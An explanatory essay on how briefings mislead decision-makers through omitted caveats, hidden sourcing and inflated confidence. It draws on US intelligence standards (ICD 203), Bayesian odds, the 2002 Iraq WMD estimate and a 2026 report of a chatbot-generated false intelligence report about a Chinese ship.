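# AI-Written Briefings and the Risk of Distorted Beliefs in Decision-Makers

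## What a briefing must tell its reader: the US intelligence standards

A briefing is a short document that lets its reader decide or supervise without reading the underlying material. Ministers, generals, company directors and regulators rely on briefings because they don't have time to read all of that material. For a long time, staff summarized it for them. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text, now do much of this work and can condense many reports into a page in minutes.

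LLMs sometimes make things up, and this is what people usually worry about in AI-written briefings. But a briefing can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in forty healthy young men, and the researchers warned against applying the result to older patients. The line "A trial found that the drug lowers blood pressure" would be accurate, but a hospital manager who relied on it to buy the drug for a geriatric ward would be making a mistake that the full report would have prevented.

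The manager had little chance of noticing that the warning was missing. A reader may spot a wrong date or an odd number, but finding an omission requires opening the source, which the briefing is meant to save the reader from doing. The same problem faces every decision-maker, meaning the person who acts on a briefing, and every overseer, meaning a person or body whose job is to check the work of others, such as a legislature or a regulator. Overseers have a further difficulty because they often get their briefings from the people they oversee.

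A faithful summary adds nothing its sources do not support, and it leaves a careful reader with about the same beliefs as reading the sources would. An editor can check for additions line by line, but checking what a reader will come to believe is harder. A list of what readers need besides the findings helps, and the US intelligence agencies have had one since 2007.

### Directive 203

The list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The directive traces back to a 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs that proved badly wrong. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) explains that Congress then passed a reform law in 2004 that made ODNI put someone in charge of the quality of finished analysis, and that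 the standards grew out of that duty.

ODNI established the standards in 2007, revised them in January 2015 and approved them again in June 2023. The changes since 2015 are small. An amendment in December 2022 gave more independence to the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Another requires analysts to train in the standards every year. The nine standards are still worded as they were in the first 2015 text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards*. ODNI's archived web page *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists ICD 203, under a notice that the agencies' policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

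Analysts must be objective, independent of politics and timely, and they must draw on all the available sources. They must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards. In plain words, a piece of analysis should:

1. describe how good its sources, data and methods are;
2. express how uncertain its main judgments are, and explain why;
3. keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. weigh other explanations and outcomes;
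5. deal with what its readers need to know, and spell out the implications;
6. argue clearly, with the main message first;
7. explain whether a judgment has changed since the last report;
8. make judgments as accurate as the information allows, including the difficult ones;
9. use pictures, maps and charts where they help.

Dissent comes under the seventh. Where two agencies differ significantly, analysts have to bring the difference to the reader's attention.

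ODNI uses the list for grading as well as instruction. It evaluates hundreds of finished products, interviews hundreds of senior readers a year and reports the results to Congress.

ICD 203 binds analysts, who form their own judgments. A summarizer has a narrower task, and should preserve the report's caveats about sources and hedges on conclusions without adding alternatives the report didn't consider. A one-page briefing can't include every qualification, because it has to leave almost everything out. ODNI tells analysts to apply the standards in a way that suits the product's purpose, deadline and readers. For a summary, a sensible test is whether the omitted material would have changed what the reader believed.

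The first four standards matter most here because they cover the parts of a report that look expendable to anyone shortening it.

### Sources, judgments and alternatives

Source characterization means telling the reader where information came from, how good the source's access and record are, and whether several reports rest on one source. ODNI lists factors that include the age of the information, the source's motives, expertise and possible bias, and possible deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a "source summary statement", a short account of how strong the sources are as a whole and which of them matter most to the key judgments. Key judgments are the main conclusions at the head of an assessment, and they are often the only part a senior reader sees. The detailed sourcing rules are in a companion directive, ICD 206, which *Intelligence Community Directives*, an index by the Federation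 of American Scientists, dates to January 2015. The index also lists a December 2024 standard on citing public and commercial information.

Separating evidence from judgment is harder than it sounds. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, imagines a surveillance team following a suspected spy, who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over at the side of the road. An AI tool that condenses the team's report to "the subject drove evasively" has replaced three observations with a conclusion. McMahon would have the tool report what the team saw, and only then add that such driving may indicate counter-surveillance, citing a source that defines the term. He then supposes that a later report shows somebody else was driving. Readers can see at once whether the observations or the inference no longer holds, but only if the first report kept them separate instead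 of just saying "evasively".

ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Analysts must also state these explicitly when an argument depends on them or when they fill an important gap in the information. They should explain how a wrong assumption would affect the judgment.

Alternative analysis sets out other explanations or outcomes that fit the evidence. For example, a driver who runs red lights may be drunk, and one who goes the wrong way down one-way streets may be lost. ODNI considers such alternatives most important when the uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have grave consequences. It also wants analysts to name the signs that would make an alternative more or less likely, which a decision-maker can then watch for. McMahon adds a requirement that AI tools explain why the alternative was less persuasive than the main judgment.

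How to confirm that an LLM does all this is an open question. A US Air Force intelligence unit asks for research on it in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The unit considers quick summaries too useful to ignore, but points out that an LLM can give different answers to identical inputs and can invent its sources. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 argued for changing the standards themselves. They were designed for lengthy written reports and scarce secrets, so the piece proposed extending them to cover the data that goes into an AI system, the prompts and the choice of model. It also warned that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports, a risk that might apply to polished prose too.

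### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The standard on uncertainty is the most technical of the four. It concerns two quantities that ordinary speech runs together. Likelihood is how probable an event or state of affairs is. Analytic confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. One sentence of each kind:

> The dockers' strike will probably end this week. We have low confidence in this judgment, because only one of the negotiators would talk to us.

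A coin toss and a match between two unfamiliar teams show the difference. Someone who knows nothing about the teams would give heads and a home win the same even chance, but a single report of an injured striker could greatly change the match estimate, while the coin estimate is solid. A decision-maker who has time to wait would want to know which kind of "even chance" a briefing is reporting.

For likelihood, ODNI prescribes estimative language, standard words that each correspond to a numerical range. Analysts choose one of two sets.

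| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable (improbably) | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable (probably) | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and analysts who do mix them must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale has no term for 0 or 100 percent, and some of its bands are wide. "Likely", for example, covers everything from slightly better than even odds to 80 percent. The table also only helps readers who have seen it, because others will attach their own numbers to the words.

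Analysts may not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack", or may mistake "high confidence" for a probability. Senior readers complained about such sentences, according to a National Intelligence University paper written around 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024. In response, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013 that put confidence and likelihood in separate statements in the President's Daily Brief. The 2015 directive made this a general rule.

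The main criticism of the standard, made in the same paper, is that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels. Under the 2007 version, analysts had to state and explain their level of confidence, but "high", "moderate" and "low" had no fixed meaning. Agencies interpreted the levels differently. All put most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The 2015 text lists factors that confidence may be based on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but it still has no criteria for the three levels. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and "moderate" seemed to be the default in most products.

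A deeper objection is that much the same factors determine likelihood and confidence, so the two cannot vary independently. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary countries. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", with moderate confidence, makes sense. "Sylvania almost certainly will invade", with low confidence, is nonsense, because nobody can be nearly sure of something on evidence they hardly trust. The paper leaves open whether the agencies should repair confidence levels, replace them or leave them alone. For someone checking a summary, the criticism means that the label "moderate confidence" conveys little without the reason that follows it, so a summary that keeps the label and cuts the reason loses most of the information.

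### Five ways to spoil a paragraph

Here is a paragraph from an invented intelligence report, about an invented country, that does what ICD 203 asks.

> Norland will probably close the Vell Strait to tankers this month. We have low confidence in this judgment because all three reports of a closure order come from one port official, who has no access to the cabinet. Satellite images show eleven patrol boats at the strait, up from four in April, although cloud hid part of the harbor then. The navy holds exercises there some springs, which would also explain the boats.

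The best-known failure is the invented fact.

> Norland will probably close the Vell Strait to tankers this month. We have low confidence in this judgment because all three reports of a closure order come from one port official, who has no access to the cabinet. Satellite images show eleven patrol boats and a minelayer at the strait, up from four boats in April, although cloud hid part of the harbor then. The navy holds exercises there in some springs, which would also explain the boats.

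There is no minelayer in the images. A checker who has the original can find this, because the briefing contains a claim to look up. An omitted caveat gives the checker nothing to look up:

> Norland will probably close the Vell Strait to tankers this month. We have low confidence in this judgment, because all three reports of a closure order come from one port official, who has no access to the cabinet. Satellite images show eleven patrol boats at the strait, up from four in April. In some years the navy holds spring exercises there, which would also explain the boats.

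The reader now believes that the fleet has nearly tripled, when some of the boats may have been under the cloud all along. One such cut may be an accident. A systematic tendency to leave out certain kinds of information, such as caveats or dissent, is omission bias. (Psychologists use the same name for something unrelated, a preference for harm by inaction.)

Next, inflated confidence:

> Norland will close the Vell Strait to tankers this month. All three reports of a closure order come from one port official, who has no access to the cabinet. Satellite images show eleven patrol boats at the strait, up from four in April, when cloud hid part of the harbor. The navy exercises there in some springs, which would also explain the boats.

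The word "probably" and the statement of low confidence are gone. All the evidence is still there, so a patient reader could work out that it does not justify the opening, but a busy reader will act on the first sentence. Confidence inflation also includes claims that are broader than the sources allow, like the one about the blood pressure drug, and claims presented as more authoritative than the evidence justifies.

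Hidden sourcing takes a smaller edit.

> Norland will probably close the Vell Strait to tankers this month. We have low confidence in this judgment. Three reports describe a closure order. Satellite images show eleven patrol boats at the strait, up from four in April, when cloud hid part of the harbor. The navy holds exercises there in some springs, which would also explain the boats.

Three reports do describe a closure order. Most people will picture three witnesses, and may wonder why the analysts are so diffident.

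Last, the missing alternative:

> Norland will probably close the Vell Strait to tankers this month. We have low confidence in this judgment, because all three reports of a closure order come from one port official, who has no access to the cabinet. Satellite images show eleven patrol boats at the strait, up from four in April, although cloud hid part of the harbor then.

Without the exercises, the boats have only one explanation on the page.

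The three versions that leave out the caveat, the shared source or the exercises contain only true sentences, so a fact-checker checking line by line would pass them all.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Simple arithmetic with odds shows how much damage such edits can do. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick's account of experiments that the CIA began in 1967, gives the example of a box holding seven red poker chips and three blue ones, where the odds of drawing red are 7 to 3. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/4, or 75 percent.

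New evidence changes the odds through its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. (The name is a nuisance here, because "likelihood" in this phrase refers to the evidence and not to the event.) The rule is

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Zlotnick imagines two boxes of chips, one 60 percent red and the other 40 percent red, and a gambler who does not know which is on the table. A red chip is 1.5 times as likely to come from the redder box (0.6/0.4), so drawing one moves even odds to 3 to 2 in favor of that box. Each further red chip multiplies the odds by this ratio and each blue one divides them by it, so twelve reds and eight blues bring the odds to about 5 to 1. Evidence that is equally likely from either box has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, however striking it looks.

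The following numbers for the Norland paragraph are invented. Before any reports came in, the odds of a closure were 1 to 4. The official's story is three times as likely if a closure is coming as if it is not, so its ratio is 3. Eleven boats would turn up in 80 percent of the months before a closure and, because of the exercises, in 40 percent of ordinary spring months, so their ratio is 2. The revised odds are 1/4 × 3 × 2, or 1.5 to 1. That is a probability of 60 percent, so "probably" is the right word.

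A reader who thinks the three reports are independent will multiply by 3 once for each report. A reader who has never heard of the exercises might expect that many boats in only 10 percent of ordinary months, and would give the boats a ratio of 8. Suppose a reader who doesn't know about the cloud gives the boats a ratio of 3 instead of 2.

| Version | Calculation | Odds | Probability | Word in ICD 203 |
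|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paragraph | 1/4 × 3 × 2 | 1.5 | 60% | probable |
| Omitted caveat | 1/4 × 3 × 3 | 2.25 | 69% | probable |
| Hidden sourcing | 1/4 × 27 × 2 | 13.5 | 93% | highly probable |
| Missing alternative | 1/4 × 3 × 8 | 6 | 86% | highly probable |

With these numbers, losing the caveat hardly matters, while the other two cuts would move a decision-maker into a different band. Different numbers would rank the three cuts differently. The CIA experimenters guarded against the sourcing error by treating several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence. They also discounted doubtful reports, at least when the risk was fabrication, by raising the ratio to the power of a reliability rating between 0 and 1. A report with a ratio of 1.5 and a rating of 0.5 counts for only about 1.2, so a reader who isn't told the rating will give the report too much weight.

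Evidence can lose almost all its weight when it is just as likely under an alternative explanation. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a large country that has threatened a small neighbor for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The troops would be strong evidence of an invasion if the alternative were that nothing much is going on, but the threats have already ruled that out. The remaining alternative is severe pressure short of war, which would bring troops to the border almost as surely as an invasion would, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the troops barely help to tell the two apart.

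Readers do not multiply like this in their heads. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick describes, people whose own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favor of war typically estimated about 2 to 1. So the table shows what the wording would justify, and actual readers may change their estimates less.

In the CIA's first full test, analysts replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 using only evidence from the time. They set the odds that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba at 1 to 10 for January. The evidence raised the odds to 1 to 3 by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. In the terms of today's directive, these odds are "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". A September briefing that used only the word "unlikely" would have matched the calculation but left out that the odds had more than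 tripled since January. Zlotnick thought that, with so few pieces of evidence, the size of that shift was perhaps the best thing an analyst could report.

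## Iraq's weapons in 2002: how human-written briefings misled their readers

US intelligence on Iraq before the invasion of March 2003 is one of the best-documented cases of misleading briefings written by people. In October 2002, while Congress was debating war, the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies judged that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stocks of biological weapons, no mobile laboratories and no revived nuclear program.

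Two inquiries compared what the agencies knew with what they told their readers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported in March 2005 and covered Iraq in a chapter cited here as the *Case Study*. The investigators could read the raw reports, the finished briefings and the writers' explanations together, which is rare, so the case gives a baseline for what trained professionals lose when they summarize.

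### How one source became several

The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who was talking to a foreign intelligence service. He said Iraq had built seven mobile units for producing biological agents. The foreign service would not let Americans question him, but it shared its notes with the Defense Department, which circulated about 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. By then his words had been translated twice. He spoke English and Arabic, the debriefers worked in another European language, and American officers translated the notes into English.

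The first assessments described this evidence fairly. The wording then grew firmer, as the records of the Senate committee and the WMD Commission show.

| Date | Who wrote or spoke | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Intelligence agencies jointly | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA's weapons center | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
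| September 2002 | CIA director, to senators | "we know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | Intelligence agencies, in the estimate | Iraq "has" mobile production facilities, according to "multiple" sources |

Some new evidence did arrive in those two years. Three other informants each supplied one report on mobile facilities, and analysts were worried about rebuilt factories and old stocks that Iraq could not account for. But one of the three, a defector introduced by an exile group, had described research laboratories rather than production units, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. The agency sent out a notice but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, and analysts began using the report again in July.

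The estimate also left out warnings about Curveball himself. The only American intelligence official to meet him before the war found him badly hung over and doubted his reliability. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used, and analysts speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive them. The estimate described him as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The WMD Commission found that the drafters apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but that a lay reader would take the word as a judgment of the man himself.

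Hiding how much depended on Curveball also misled people who might have corrected the error. Around the time of the estimate, a foreign official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the claim. In December one of his subordinates argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. The next day an aide to the CIA's deputy director wrote a summary that gave five reasons to believe Curveball and acknowledged "legitimate questions", but played down the subordinate's objections. In the commission's account, the criticism seems to have become milder as it was written down and passed up the hierarchy. The commission found no evidence that it reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who spent days removing doubtful claims from his February 2003 speech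 to the United Nations but kept the one based on Curveball.

### Counting the same source three times

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the laboratories exist, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like Curveball's is four times as likely if they exist as if they don't. (Both numbers are invented.) Counted once, the report gives

1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds, which is 50 percent.

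A reader who takes it for three independent reports will calculate

1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or odds of 16 to 1, which is 94 percent.

In the vocabulary of ICD 203, the reader has gone from "roughly even chance" to "very likely" without learning anything new.

The multiplication is valid only if each report, given the earlier ones, is still four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That may hold for a separate witness. But a man who has told a story once will probably tell it again whether or not it is true, so his second telling has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move the odds. The same applies to later tellings, unless they add details that somebody can check.

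The same calculation shows how much each missing source warning would change a reader's belief. A reader who trusts all three witnesses is 94 percent confident. If one turns out to be a fabricator who would have told the story whether or not it was true, his ratio drops to 1 and the reader's confidence should fall to 80 percent. If another was only repeating what the remaining witness said, it should fall to 50 percent, and if that remaining witness was lying too, it should return to 20 percent. A briefing could include any of these warnings in a few words.

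However, analysts in 2002 started well above 20 percent. Iraq had hidden large weapons programs before the Gulf War of 1991, and both inquiries found that analysts had come to presume it was doing so again. Someone who starts at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, and correctly counts a single report once also ends at 16 to 1. A strong prior belief can therefore have the same effect as two imaginary witnesses, and readers can't tell from a high final figure which of the two produced it. The Senate committee blamed "group think" and found that nobody had used the agencies' own methods for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates. A faithful summary of the analysts' work would have repeated their mistaken conclusions but shown readers how little evidence there was.

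### The aluminum tubes and the missing experts

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

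According to the WMD Commission, the CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, but added that all of them accepted the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. That was true, but the strength of the evidence also depended on how likely Iraq was to buy the tubes if it only wanted rockets. This was quite likely, since the tubes fitted an existing rocket, so the purchase was much weaker evidence of a nuclear program. The Senate committee concluded that the CIA's director did not know every agency's view before September 2002, and so until then could have given the president only the CIA's.

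The estimate recorded the dissent but attributed the nuclear interpretation to "most agencies". The Senate committee counted four agencies on that side, but two of them specialize in collecting intelligence, one from intercepted communications and the other from imagery. The agencies that analyze intelligence from all sources were split two to two. The WMD Commission warned that "most agencies believe" can hide a dissenter who knows more than the majority. Giving Energy's view its full weight would not have settled whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, though, because Energy still thought so on other evidence. Only the State Department's bureau disagreed with that conclusion.

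The estimate's key judgments also omitted caveats that appeared in its body. The agencies judged the chances even that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons program, and in the body they added that "credible evidence is limited". The officers in charge left this out of the key judgments, partly to save space and partly because they expected people to read both. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that anyone who read only the key judgment would "absolutely" have been misled. Without the caveat, readers could assume that the even odds rested on stronger evidence than they did.

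On October 4, three days after the agencies approved the estimate, the CIA director published an unclassified white paper. Its key judgments had almost the same layout and substance, but the Senate committee set the two texts side by side and found differences such as these:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
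| Chemical stocks | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, though "we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Aluminum tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for delivering biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees and suggests reconnaissance | Most analysts think they are probably for delivering biological agents |

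The claim in the first row also involves Curveball. The committee found that the judgment about the biological program rested mainly on the mobile laboratories, and therefore largely on him. By October 2002, the public was reading the claim as plain fact. Less than two years earlier, the agencies had attributed it to a single source and could not confirm it.

The officer responsible told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" for purely stylistic reasons. He said the paper might appear without a named author, so "we" would refer to nobody, and he thought the heading "key judgments" made the status of the sentences clear. A 1998 white paper on the same subject had almost entirely avoided "we" but kept words like "probably" and "apparently". Officials said they left the names of dissenting agencies out of the 2002 paper to avoid suggesting a cover story to Iraq. The committee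 concluded that the 2002 paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments, and noted that in both disputes the dissenters were widely regarded as the leading experts. The drafters also wrote that Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", a phrase missing from the corresponding judgment in the estimate.

The officials' explanations are plausible, and if they are true, the white paper could have misled readers without anyone intending it. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, is more suspicious, noting that a July 2002 draft of the white paper predates the estimate it was supposed to summarize. The committee's account partly supports his suspicion. Work on the white paper began in May, after a White House meeting, and the staff took the key judgments from the estimate later.

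### The president's daily briefs

The President's Daily Brief is a set of short articles that the president receives each morning. The White House refused to show the Senate committee the ones on Iraq. The WMD Commission saw a limited selection and found the estimate's faults in them "in a magnified manner". The articles often gave no sign of uncertainty, used information from the known fabricator, and cited multiple sources for claims that depended very heavily on one. Some of their titles were more alarmist than the text.

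The format caused some of the trouble. Short articles left little room for doubt, and the WMD Commission thought their attention-grabbing headlines left none. It also found that a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation, even when all of them came from the same source. This is the same triple counting spread over months, and it is harder to notice because each article may be accurate about its own source. Readers' questions added to the repetition. When a policymaker asked about an article, the answer came back as another article, so other readers saw even more reports on the topic. The Commission suspected that this exposure also led people to read the estimate's confidence levels as higher than intended.

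The White House (2005) quoted the WMD Commission's finding that the intelligence in the briefs was not "markedly different" from what Congress had received in the estimate. The same passage calls the briefs "more alarmist and less nuanced". Both can be true, because the same intelligence can leave different impressions. But the evidence of the briefs' effect on readers is weaker than the evidence on the white paper, because the commission read the texts and interviewed officials but did not measure anyone's beliefs. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that policymakers were sometimes surprised when longer reports gave a different view from the daily brief. The commission recommended plain two- or three-word titles, such as "North Korea-Nuclear", and a fair account of dissent in the daily articles.

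Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* objected that both had avoided the question of whether President Bush and his aides overstated the intelligence they received. The Senate committee addressed this in a later report, which found, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons. Bad briefings therefore explain only part of what the public came to believe.

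### The reform law, and a test of the standards in 2026

The agencies had neglected long-standing principles. The Senate committee quotes Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, who wrote in 1964 that readers must be able to tell what is known for certain from what is reasoned judgment. The CIA taught new analysts to question assumptions and include caveats. In December 2004, five months after the committee's report, Congress made these principles legal duties.

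The law, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, also responded to the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. It created a director of national intelligence and, according to ODNI, established the duties to review finished analysis and provide an ombuds. Congress passed the law about halfway through the WMD Commission's work, so the commission's report did not prompt it. But the report added pressure for common terms of certainty and clear reporting of disagreements, and both were in the standards by the 2015 version of ICD 203. The directive's rules on describing sources, explaining uncertainty and reporting dissent would each have applied to a failure in 2002.

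In February 2026 a dispute at the CIA raised the question of whether such standards are enough. Its director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or "substantive revision" of 19 reports. According to the CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in an independent review of hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review under the deputy director agreed that they did not meet the standards. The agency also said that they were not independent of political considerations. It published redacted versions of three, on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, shortages of contraceptives in the pandemic, and women's role in recruiting for violent white extremism. Lyngaas (2026) points out in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that one of the three dated from each of the Obama, first Trump and Biden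 administrations. The CIA will delete the reports from its databases, according to New Kerala's *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*, which cites The Washington Post.

C-Fam, an advocacy group that supports the retractions, makes the more specific charge that the contraception report relied mainly on organizations that stood to receive the funding it favored. If so, readers needed to know about that interest, since ICD 203 directs analysts to consider a source's motives.

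Critics see political pressure. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected that such decisions belong to intelligence professionals (*Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). A Lawfare article describes the withdrawn analysis as apparently sound and notes that the advisory board includes Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that analysts will learn which conclusions are acceptable. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that people in the intelligence agencies are learning to keep quiet because of firings and revoked security clearances.

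The press release does not say which standard each report failed, and it makes only three of the 19 public, so outsiders can't judge most of the case. If the agency is right, substandard reports stayed in circulation for years despite the standards and the reviews. If the critics are right, officials used the language of the standards to remove conclusions they disliked. In either case, how well the standards work depends on the people applying them. The Senate committee's comparison of the estimate with the white paper is easier to trust because readers can see the sentences from both documents.

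### What carries over to AI-written summaries

Much of what went wrong in 2002 could also go wrong in AI-written briefings. The Senate committee described "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. An LLM that summarizes other summaries has the same problem, because it cannot restore a caveat that an earlier writer cut. A system that does not trace the source of each report may also count a hundred reports from one informant as broad support. A style instruction to avoid the first person could remove "we judge" from every page. And if a database still holds a fabricator's report without the warning notice, an AI search tool can retrieve it, as the analysts did.

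The most obvious difference is volume. The agencies put together the 90-page estimate in less than three weeks, largely from existing papers, which was unusually fast. An LLM can write a fresh briefing for every official who asks, so a single weak source could reach the same minister several times in a morning. In 2002, rival agencies could also insist on recording their dissent. An office that gets all its summaries from one model has no equivalent unless it sets one up, for example by having a second system look only for disagreements, which would cost little.

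The other difference is that investigators cannot question an LLM as they would a human author. Senate staff interviewed more than 200 people and learned that "we judge" was cut for style and the smallpox caveat partly for space. Human testimony can also be unreliable. The division chief said he had warned both the CIA's director and its deputy director about Curveball, but the deputy director did not remember any such warning, and the director said he and the division chief had not discussed Curveball at all. An LLM can also give a reason for leaving something out, but it composes that reason afterwards, and the reason may not describe what actually caused the omission. However, investigators can run the same model on the same documents many times, change one instruction, and see whether the caveat comes back, which they could not do with the drafters of 2002. To do this, they need the original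 documents, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

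## The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated in the US military. According to the report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to board it, but officials called off the operation after discovering that an analyst had relied on an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

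The public account of the ship comes from one news story, whereas two official inquiries read the drafts of the Iraq estimate, so conclusions about the ship have to be more tentative. The case is still worth reconstructing because AI produced the false claim and then made it look like a finished intelligence report.

### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The analyst worked for a special operations command and entered some intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board, into a chatbot. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which recounts CNN's findings, traces this intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government databases. Its answer described the cargo as nuclear weapons components.

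The analyst didn't notice the mistake and used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which then circulated. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was "formatted like any other," and commanders treated it as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship.

Military aircraft were already flying and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The ship continued on its voyage.

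### What the evidence consists of

CNN's reporters relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes a long extract from their text, which shows how many of the four supported each detail. Two described the preparations to board. One of those two and another source said planes were in the air. A single source provided the two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war".

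The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Four people agree on the outline, so something close to this probably happened. But outsiders can't tell how many of them saw the events and how many heard about them from colleagues, and people who leak such a story may have a view on how fast the military should adopt AI.

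Several facts that would help explain the error are missing. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, although ynet reports that a former senior official said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The analyst's exact prompts are unknown too, and they could matter a lot. "What is this ship carrying?" is neutral, while "Could this cargo be for a nuclear program?" invites a yes, and even a correct answer to a "could" question may mean very little. The CIA's argument about Iraq's aluminum tubes had the same weakness.

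It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made the conclusion up. But a chatbot can also misread an ambiguous product name in a genuine document, or repeat a false claim it found online. An analyst who looked for the supporting document would find none if the conclusion was made up, but in the other two cases would find one and have to read it critically.

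Other outlets soon retold CNN's story, so their articles all rest on one account, though some of the details changed. The most important change is in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, where a special operations analyst discovers that AI had generated the report. In CNN's text, officials discovered this when they "dug deeper into the report put together by a special operations command analyst". In the retelling, the report's author seems to have become the person who checked it. The difference matters because the case would be mildly reassuring about ordinary care if the analyst had caught the mistake, but in CNN's version the analyst missed it twice.

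| Detail | CNN's report | A retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the error | Officials who examined the report | The Jerusalem Post: the analyst |
| Who misidentified the cargo | The chatbot | The Straits Times, in its one-line summary: the analyst (the article itself blames the chatbot) |
| Who described the boarding preparations | Two sources | ynet: all four sources |
| How close it came to war | One source's opinion | Slashdot: a plain statement in the headline |

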